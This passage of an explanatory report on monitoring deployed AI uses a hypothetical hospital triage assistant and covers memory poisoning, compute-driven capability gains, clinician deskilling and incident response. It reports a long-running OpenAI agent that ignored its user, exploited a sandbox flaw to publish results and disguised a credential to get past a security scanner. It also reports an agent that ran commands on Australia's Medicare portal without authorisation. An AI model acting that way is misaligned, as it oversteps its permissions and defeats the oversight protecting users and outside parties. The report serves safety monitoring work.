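| Extra safety training after self-training | 59.5% safe answers | 62.75% | More computing, and still below the original level | Shao and colleagues |
| Telling the coding agent that memories are only references | 54.4% refusals | 66.9% | Far below the original 99.4% | Shao and colleagues |
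| Telling an agent to judge outside code before using it | 7% of malicious projects refused | 69% | Still accepts almost a third | Shao and colleagues |
| Safety instruction in the step that picks the best answer | 5.6% refusals | 13.1% | Below the original 36.3% | Shao and colleagues |
| Safety instructions against misleading memories | 76% unsafe answers | 56% | Little effect in tasks with tools | Xie and colleagues |
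| Tools to correct memories and search the web | 76% unsafe answers | 38% | Extra steps, and 50% unsafe after three rounds with biased feedback | Xie and colleagues |

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but none of the instructions tested restored the original behaviour. The correction tool did better, perhaps partly because the agent could also look things up. Most models became worse at spotting misleading memories over successive rounds, so the hospital could not leave the memory entirely to the agent.

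Finally, the hospital needs a way to reset the agent. Shao and colleagues' checklist for such agents includes a tested rollback to a known safe state, a log of every change an agent makes to itself, and human approval for high-stakes actions. Restoring last month's notes loses a month of useful corrections, and clearing the memory loses all of them. A reset also cannot fix weaknesses in the model itself. In MemEvoBench, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to about half of the first-round questions even with no memory.

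## New users, longer tasks, added tools and growing reliance

Even if an assistant's weights, instructions and memory never change, people may use it for something new, give it longer tasks or more tools, or stop checking its answers.

### New users and new purposes

Suppose the hospital's telephone advice line starts using the emergency department's triage assistant. The release tests paired every description of symptoms with readings from a bedside monitor, but callers have no monitor, and many are describing someone else's symptoms. The assistant will probably still suggest an urgency level for every call. The advice line's managers know the assistant passed its tests but may not know what the tests contained.

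General-purpose chatbots can acquire new uses without anyone deciding to add them. As ChatGPT spread, people turned to it for life advice and emotional support as well as search, coding and writing, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company originally specified one ideal behaviour for all users, and only later added protections for those it knew to be under 18.

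In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company published no failure rates.

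The activation condition here is conversation length, which users control. Suppose safeguards fail in 1% of short sensitive conversations and 5% of long ones. If long conversations grow from 2% to 20% of the total, the overall failure rate rises from 1.08% to 1.8%. A test of only single messages would miss the increase.

In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that after an update to the default model, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI tested long conversations separately, using realistic scenarios that were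 likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable.

OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory responses on these subjects had fallen by 65% in real traffic, similar to the 61% drop in the first test, from 23% to 9%. But the company wrote the definitions and ran the tests itself, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not say how common unsatisfactory responses had been in real traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate how many remain. Even a low rate could affect many people, because OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

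Sometimes the warning signs appear in one conversation and the risky request in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests, the updates as a whole improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or one from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe.

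### A long-running agent that OpenAI paused

An agent may work for hours without anyone looking, whereas the user in a conversation reads each answer before the next one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI limited and monitored its use, but the model still behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

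In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its user had told it to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, was meant to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted its work.

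Pausing or rolling back a model cannot undo a publication. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful, private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did so to get past the scanner.

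OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step of such a plan can look acceptable on its own. The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can halt the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better.

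Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated every action they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI gave no detection rates, and the model did not always repeat the same actions in the replays. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that is a short period of limited use.

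The model was also new, so the incidents do not show the effect of longer tasks alone. The sandbox is a clearer example of latent risk, because its vulnerability did no harm until a more persistent model was used. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same kind of restriction.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

If each step of a task has a probability *p* of a serious error, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one serious error in *n* steps is

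1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Steps | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

An agent that gets through 99% of ten-step tests without a serious error may seem reliable. If a deployer gives it 1,000-step tasks and its error rate per step stays the same, almost two-thirds of those tasks will include a serious error. To keep the risk at 1% per task, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 steps.

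Real steps are unlikely to be independent, and the dependence can make the result better or worse. Errors may cluster because an agent that misunderstands its task at the start will act on the misunderstanding throughout. In an extreme case, an agent might misunderstand one task in 1,000 and make an error at every step of that task, but none in the other 999. The average error rate per step would still be 0.1%, but only 0.1% of tasks would contain an error, however long the tasks were.

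The error rate may also rise during a task, as the finding about forgotten instructions suggests. If the rate is 0.1% per step for the first 100 steps and 0.2% for the next 900, the chance of at least one serious error in 1,000 steps is 85%. An agent's repeated attempts to get round a restriction are also related, because it may learn from each failure. But an agent that checks its work may correct an early error before it does harm.

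A deployer should therefore test complete tasks of the length it intends to allow, and count how many contain a serious error. If none of 300 tasks does, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the chance of a serious error per task. This calculation requires the tasks to be independent of each other, but not the steps within them.

### More capability without a new model

A released model can also become more capable if users let it do more computation before it has to stop, or if someone gives it better scaffolding, the software that divides up its work, runs its tools and keeps its notes.

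Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such techniques and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

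where C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is what an unenhanced model would need to perform as well as the enhanced one. For example, researchers fine-tuned a model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates, it outperformed GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, while the fine-tuning cost about 0.1% of the original training.

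Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and were not highly confident in any single estimate, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. But they are right that few organisations can afford to train a leading model, while many can improve one cheaply after its release.

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, a more recent study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how raising that cap on cybersecurity tasks changed each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

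The figure of 14 hours is rough. AISI has also written that without the lower cap, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon, which suggests that the tasks are too short to measure the best models well. It is clearer that larger token budgets help models complete longer tasks. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

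Anyone willing to pay could obtain these gains. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, and that a run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. In AISI's tests on two simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

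More computation does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a wider study by researchers at AISI and two universities, allowed unlimited attempts at each task, in some cases with feedback on whether an answer was correct. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see whether each attempt worked, but a nurse who asks for an urgency level usually gets no such feedback, so the hospital has less reason to expect its triage assistant to improve with more computation.

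Scaffolding can matter as much as the budget. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an already released model, on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history to make room for new material.

The effect on a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was also large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Testing only with the standard software would therefore have badly underestimated the model. The higher-scoring run also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the reasoning-preserving software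 when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

### What old capability tests still show

A capability score measures a model's performance with a particular budget, set of tools and scaffold. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. So a model released because it failed a test of dangerous skills might pass the same test a year later.

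AISI found that success on its tasks rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Its illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is an increase of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the price of tokens halved every year, a user who spent the same amount on each attempt could afford 16 million tokens after three years and would succeed about 21% of the time. An attacker may also need only one success, and ten independent attempts at a 5% success rate have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

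Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. A provider can use a curve of scores at several budgets to set the size of the buffer. The curve can't predict the effect of a new kind of tool or scaffold, so the provider should retest older models still in use whenever a technique produces large gains elsewhere. The validity boundary should also include the budget, tools and scaffold, and a change to any of them should trigger a re-evaluation.

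A new tool can increase the harm an agent's errors cause as well as what the agent can do. Suppose the hospital lets the triage assistant look up patients' records, and later lets it send emails so that it can notify family doctors. Either permission may be acceptable alone, but together they allow the assistant to send a patient's record to the wrong person. Five tools form 10 pairs, and 15 tools form 105, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical. The hospital could instead label each tool by what it can reach, and require a review before any agent can both read private data and send information outside the hospital.

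### When people stop catching errors

Most of these safeguards depend on someone noticing when the system is wrong. In the emergency department, an error rate of 5% produces 300 wrong suggestions a month. Nurses who catch four in five of these miss 60. If they grow used to the assistant and catch only three in five, they miss 120, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

People may miss more errors because they pay less attention, or because they lose the skill to recognise errors. A reliable assistant makes both more likely. A nurse who gets one suggestion for each of 20 patients in a shift sees about one wrong suggestion per shift if the error rate is 5%, but only about one every five shifts if it is 1%. At the lower rate, she gets less practice at correcting the assistant and has less reason to expect errors.

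In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was then on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

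| Period | AI during the examination | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

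The study was observational, so something other than AI that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled between the two periods, and the later patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the examinations had become more hurried.

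The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before AI was introduced. Both later rates would be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas. After adjustment, the difference between AI-assisted examinations and the earlier ones was not statistically significant, so this comparison is inconclusive. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter more for cancer, also hardly changed.

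A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's change from the first period to the last was statistically significant.

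The trial contradicts the Polish study less strongly than it appears to. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The planned sample was also small. The researchers calculated that 688 examinations would be enough for each group of doctors, but by the usual formula, detecting a change from 30% to 35% with 80% power takes about 1,370 in each period.

The two studies also tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would suggest AI affects doctors' attention more than their skill. An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite gives this some support, since doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. Even a temporary effect would matter if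 a hospital's AI failed in the afternoon, because its staff would have been relying on it that morning.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill, so a hospital should measure the effect on its own staff. It can test how well nurses judge cases unaided before introducing the assistant, then repeat the test every few months with new cases of similar difficulty. If it introduces the assistant in stages and randomly chooses which nurses start first, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group, which the Polish study lacked. Occasional days without AI may not be enough to prevent a decline, since the Polish doctors had many such days.

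### Monitoring how people use the system

To notice new uses, a deployer needs to know what people do with the system, but reading their conversations would invade their privacy and take too long. Anthropic described one solution, a system called Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries using embeddings, and a model writes a short description of each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, and analysts see only the descriptions and sizes of the rest.

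Clustering users' questions can reveal uses that nobody thought to search for, such as an advice line using a triage tool built for another service. Dropping small groups protects the people in them but also hides rare uses. Suppose the provider of the medicine assistant clusters a million questions and drops any group with fewer than 50 users. At release, about 10 of the questions would concern children, so analysts would not see that group. A year later, about 100 would, and the group would probably appear.

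For agents, the deployer should also count the steps in each task and look at the longest tasks as well as the typical one. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month, each with 10 steps, and users then extend 1% of them to 1,000 steps. The median stays at 10 steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, the expected number of serious errors rises from 100 a month to 199, and the longest 1% of tasks account for about half of them.

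Logs can also show which tools each agent may use, whether it can change data or only read it, and what share of its actions go ahead without a person's approval. A rise in that share may mean that users have found the agent trustworthy, or that they are tired of reviewing each action. Someone has to watch or interview the users to find out which, because the logs would look the same in both cases.

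Intent is even harder to infer. A nurse, a novelist and a person in danger might all ask the same question about an overdose, and a clustering system would put them in one group. Earlier conversations might help distinguish the three users, which is why OpenAI introduced its safety summaries. But a system that unlinks conversations from users to protect privacy also loses that evidence. People with harmful purposes can also lie about them or spread their requests over several accounts.

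Classifiers that search for rare signs of intent have the same false-alarm problem as the sepsis alarm. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about 4% of its flags would be right. Such a classifier could direct people to support, where a false alarm does little harm, but a provider should not use it alone to decide whom to ban.

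The counts can also change because the way they are measured changes. OpenAI warned that its estimates may shift as it refines its definitions and methods, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A deployer that updates a classifier should run the old and new versions on the same sample of conversations. If the new version finds twice as many cases in that sample, a doubling of the monthly count after the update is not evidence that users have changed.

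## Organising monitoring and acting on a warning

The person who notices a problem often cannot fix it. A triage nurse may see the assistant give a very ill patient too low a priority, but she does not know whether the supplier changed the model that morning. The supplier knows about the change but may never learn what happened to the patient.

### Who can see what

| | Can see | Usually cannot see | Can do |
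| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Changes to the model, and traffic from many customers | What happened after the answer | Restrict, repair or withdraw the model for everyone |
| Deployer | Local cases, outcomes and staff behaviour | Training data, and failures at other sites | Change settings and tools, or stop using the system |
| Users | Single wrong answers and their context | Whether an error is part of a pattern | Correct the error and report it |
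| Outside researchers | Differences between versions and providers | Private logs and outcomes | Test the system and publish the results |

The provider can detect rare failures more easily than a single hospital because it can combine reports. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 72,000, which is about one a year in the hypothetical emergency department. If the rate doubled, the department would see about two cases a year, which would not look unusual. A provider with 50 such customers would see about 100 cases instead of 50, far more than chance would explain. But it can only count the cases that hospitals report.

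Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see most of how the model is used, or control that use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how developers can restrict a dangerous model after release, but excludes open models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The provider can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. A deployer that runs its own copy gains some protection, because nobody can change the model without the deployer's knowledge, but it has to do the monitoring that a provider might otherwise have done.

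Hospitals already divide this work with their vendors. Epic supplied its sepsis alarm, while each hospital set the alert level and could pause the alerts. The second version is trained locally, so two hospitals that buy it no longer have the same model. Each hospital therefore has more to check, because a good test result at one is weaker evidence about the other.

The triage hospital could write this division of duties into its contract. The supplier would announce changes in advance, keep the previous version available for 90 days, and tell every customer about any serious failure at one of them. The hospital would test the assistant on its own patients, follow their outcomes, check nurses' skills and control the off switch. Each duty needs a single owner, because otherwise the supplier may assume the hospital checks for missing readings, while the hospital assumes the software rejects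 incomplete cases.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 to ask practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. They published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

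They sorted the comments and extracts into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply them to the triage assistant.

| Category | What to monitor | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of wrong urgency levels |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Slow or missing replies |
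| Human factors | The quality and transparency of its dealings with people | Share of errors that nurses catch |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in a patient's typed account |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Use of patients' records within privacy rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Access to emergency care across a region |

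A larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature concerned human factors, and a smaller share concerned security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have studied human factors too little. Few studies have examined whether doctors lose skill when they use AI, which is consistent with that suggestion.

Participants described a shortage of trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. Useful measures also differ between uses, which makes shared tools hard to build. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the findings, lists fragmented logging and the difficulty of detecting drift among the barriers. In the hospital, for example, the suggestion may be stored in the assistant's software, the nurse's decision in the patient's file, and the model version on the supplier's servers. If the three records do not share a case number, staff may be unable to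 reconstruct how an error happened.

Other barriers come from limited access to information. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and shares what it finds. Employers may not know either, because staff sometimes ask AI services work questions through personal accounts. In one cited experiment, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed.

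Privacy limits how far organisations can close these gaps. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a provider may have promised business customers not to share their information. Removing names may not be enough, since the times and details of an agent's actions can help identify its user. Instead of sharing logs, a hospital could send its supplier the model version, a count of the errors and an invented case that reproduces the fault.

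Monitoring also takes money, computing power and qualified staff, and competition gives companies a reason to release products quickly and share little information. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up as a system gains users.

Rao and colleagues document these problems but do not prescribe a method for solving them. Their counts of comments and papers show what people discussed, not how often each problem occurs or how much harm it does. People who attend a monitoring workshop also probably think about monitoring more than most deployers do. The findings are most useful as a checklist of what a monitoring plan might have missed. One gap a participant named was "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

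### From a warning to a decision

Suppose that on a Tuesday, 14 of the hospital's 200 patients have no oxygen reading in the assistant's log. The usual number is three, and the alert level in the register is eight.

Staff first check whether the signal is a logging fault. They compare the log with the bedside monitors and the data the assistant received. If the assistant received the readings and the log lost them, only the log needs repair. In this case, the monitors displayed a reading for all 14 patients, but the assistant received a blank for each.

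The next task is to find which assumption failed. One assumption in the register is that readings are complete, and they no longer are. Technicians have been installing new software on the monitors, a few at a time, since the previous Thursday. The model's version number and instructions have not changed, so there is no reason to suspect an update to the assistant.

Staff then estimate exposure, meaning how many people the fault could have affected. The number of blanks passed the alert level on Tuesday, but staff also count the previous five days because each had six blanks, twice the usual number. That makes 44 cases in all. Nurses reassess all 44 and find four that the assistant rated too low. Their colleagues had corrected three of these at the time, and the hospital telephones the fourth patient.

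The hospital blocks suggestions for patients whose readings are incomplete and asks the technicians to restore the old monitor software. Watching more closely would not be enough, because staff know that the fault is real and dangerous. Going back to an earlier version of the assistant would not help, since the assistant did not cause the problem. Shutting it down would remove useful suggestions for the 93% of patients whose readings are complete.

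Before lifting the block, staff re-test the whole path from monitor to suggestion, using the 44 cases as well as the usual test set. They then restore suggestions for incomplete cases in one group of beds before the others. The test of the feed should allow a few blanks, because even a properly repaired feed would fail a rule of no blanks in 200 cases about 95% of the time. If the hospital allows up to six blanks in 200 cases, a repaired feed will pass about 97% of the time, and one that still drops 7% of readings will pass about 1% of the time.

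This order suits a fault that staff can investigate within an hour. But if the possible harm is severe and a restriction causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, the hospital should restrict first and investigate afterwards. Even if only one such warning in ten is real, having nurses work without some suggestions for an hour does little harm compared with leaving a very ill patient in the queue.

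### Choosing a correction

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of deployment correction: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. The other responses to a warning are closer monitoring and rollback.

| Correction | Example | Suited to | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer watching | Review 80 cases a day instead of 40 | A weak signal and reversible harm | Any harm continues |
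| User restriction | Show suggestions only to senior nurses | Misuse or confusion in one group | People may share accounts |
| Frequency limit | Cap the emails an agent may send per hour | Harm that grows with speed or volume | Slows the harm without removing the cause |
| Feature or tool restriction | Disconnect the agent's email | A hazard that needs one tool | The agent may find another route |
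| Use restriction | Give no suggestions for children | A failure in one group or task | Someone has to recognise the cases |
| Rollback | Restore last month's version or memory | A harmful update or bad memory | Cannot undo a change in patients or users |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the assistant | Severe or unexplained harm | Everyone loses the benefit |

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides which events call for a correction and who may order one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest modelling the responsible team on a security operations centre, which typically works around the clock.

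In one hypothetical example, a company raises the number of requests that users may make per hour. The old limit had forced automated agents to stop after a few minutes, and the higher one makes them practical and popular. Journalists then discover that a political group is using the agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit, exempts customers whose work is critical to safety, and lifts the limit again several months later, after adding other protections. The limit had kept a hazard dormant, although the company had probably thought of it as a commercial setting. Because the example is hypothetical, it is not evidence that such a correction works in practice. The company also acts only after the harm has become news.

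Practice in 2026 extends the framework to corrections that apply to a single session, as with the monitor OpenAI built for its long-running agent. Developers also need corrections before release, because an agent in training may already have internet access. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it should not, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

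### Why shutdown gets harder

Shutting down a system becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. Suppose a hospital nurse takes four minutes to triage a patient with an AI assistant and five without it. At 200 patients a day, switching the assistant off adds 3 hours and 20 minutes of work daily. In the first month, the hospital still has enough nurses to absorb this. Two years later, it may have used the saved time to cut a shift, and the remaining nurses may be out of practice. A warning that would have justified a shutdown at release may no longer justify one, even though the assistant is just as dangerous.

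Providers face this problem on a larger scale, since thousands of businesses may have built products on a model before anyone finds the hazard. A company that withdraws a model also risks losing income, facing legal claims, damaging its reputation and losing customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow for corrections from the start, so customers expect them, and that developers define fallback options for customers before an interruption.

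A fallback plan makes it easier to act on a warning. The hospital's plan could name the nurses it would call in, the paper form they would use, and how many hours the department could work that way. The hospital should practise the plan on a quiet morning every month, which would also show how well nurses judge cases unaided. If the practice shows that the department can manage for only two hours, managers will know that any shutdown requires extra staff. The speed of the switch to the fallback also matters, given that OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

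A second AI product can serve as a fallback only if the hospital has tested it as thoroughly as the first and the two run on different underlying models.

The exemption in the hypothetical example needs similar care. An emergency service can reasonably keep its access if the danger is other people misusing the model, but it may be the customer that most needs to stop using the model if the danger is wrong answers.

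### Delay in the Medicare case

Even a good procedure depends on someone noticing the problem and telling the right people. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

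The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor".

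The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
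| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email and start work on it | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

Better detection could have shortened only the first 54 days. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency, and the news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it daily, and almost 36 hours passed before they began to deal with the message. A year earlier, a participant in the NIST workshops had described the same confusion about where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

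Services Australia was the owner of a computer that someone else's agent had entered, rather than a customer reporting a faulty product. A developer estimating exposure therefore has to include outsiders whose systems the agent touched, and needs a way to reach them quickly.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. If the 48 hours ran from the discovery,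 they show that OpenAI disclosed the hack faster, but not whether it also detected it faster.

The first account of the damage was also incomplete. In September, Marles described the agent's contact with three other government sites as entirely normal. Within days, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed more than one government website in unauthorised ways. An early notice should therefore state the known facts, label the exposure estimate as provisional and give a date for the next update.

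A parliamentary committee and a rapid government review have since examined the case. In October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, Xinhua reported. The review made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider mandatory incident reports. The government accepted them all in November but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised that the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Without the findings, the public has no official explanation for that failure. Evidence of what the agent did inside the portal also comes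 largely from OpenAI's own review. The released emails are better evidence of how the warning moved through the government.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI found the breach by searching the records of billions of evaluation and training runs. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, it could not have searched them in August. Hospitals have a similar reason to keep logs, but theirs contain patients' details, and a larger store does more harm if it leaks. A hospital could keep full records for a limited period, such as 90 days, and simple counts for several years. It could then date a change it discovered late, though it could not re-examine every case.

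Staff time often costs more than storage. If nurses review 40 cases a day at three minutes each, the work takes two hours a day, or 730 hours a year. The work is proportionally greater for small deployers, because noticing a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10% takes about 200 reviewed cases, whether a department sees 200 patients a day or 20. The smaller department would have to review every patient for ten days. Several small hospitals could share the work by pooling their reviews, as long as they use the same version of the assistant and have similar patients.

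False alarms take time too, and they cause alarm fatigue, in which people who have seen many of them respond slowly or stop responding. Suppose the hospital tracks 20 measures, and each gives a false alarm about once every 237 days, like the CUSUM described earlier. The hospital would then get about 31 false alarms a year. If three real problems also set off alarms, fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Staff who get used to this may properly investigate only half of the alarms, and would then catch one or two of the three problems.

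The hospital would probably catch more problems with fewer, better-chosen measures. With only the six best, it would have about nine false alarms a year. If those six cover two of the three real problems, and staff have time to investigate every alarm, they will catch both.

The objection is that the third problem now has no alarm. People tend to choose measures for hazards that have already caused trouble, so they will tend to drop the measures for hazards that haven't. A latent hazard causes no trouble until its activation condition occurs, so a hospital that kept only the measures that had raised useful alarms would lose its protection against latent hazards.

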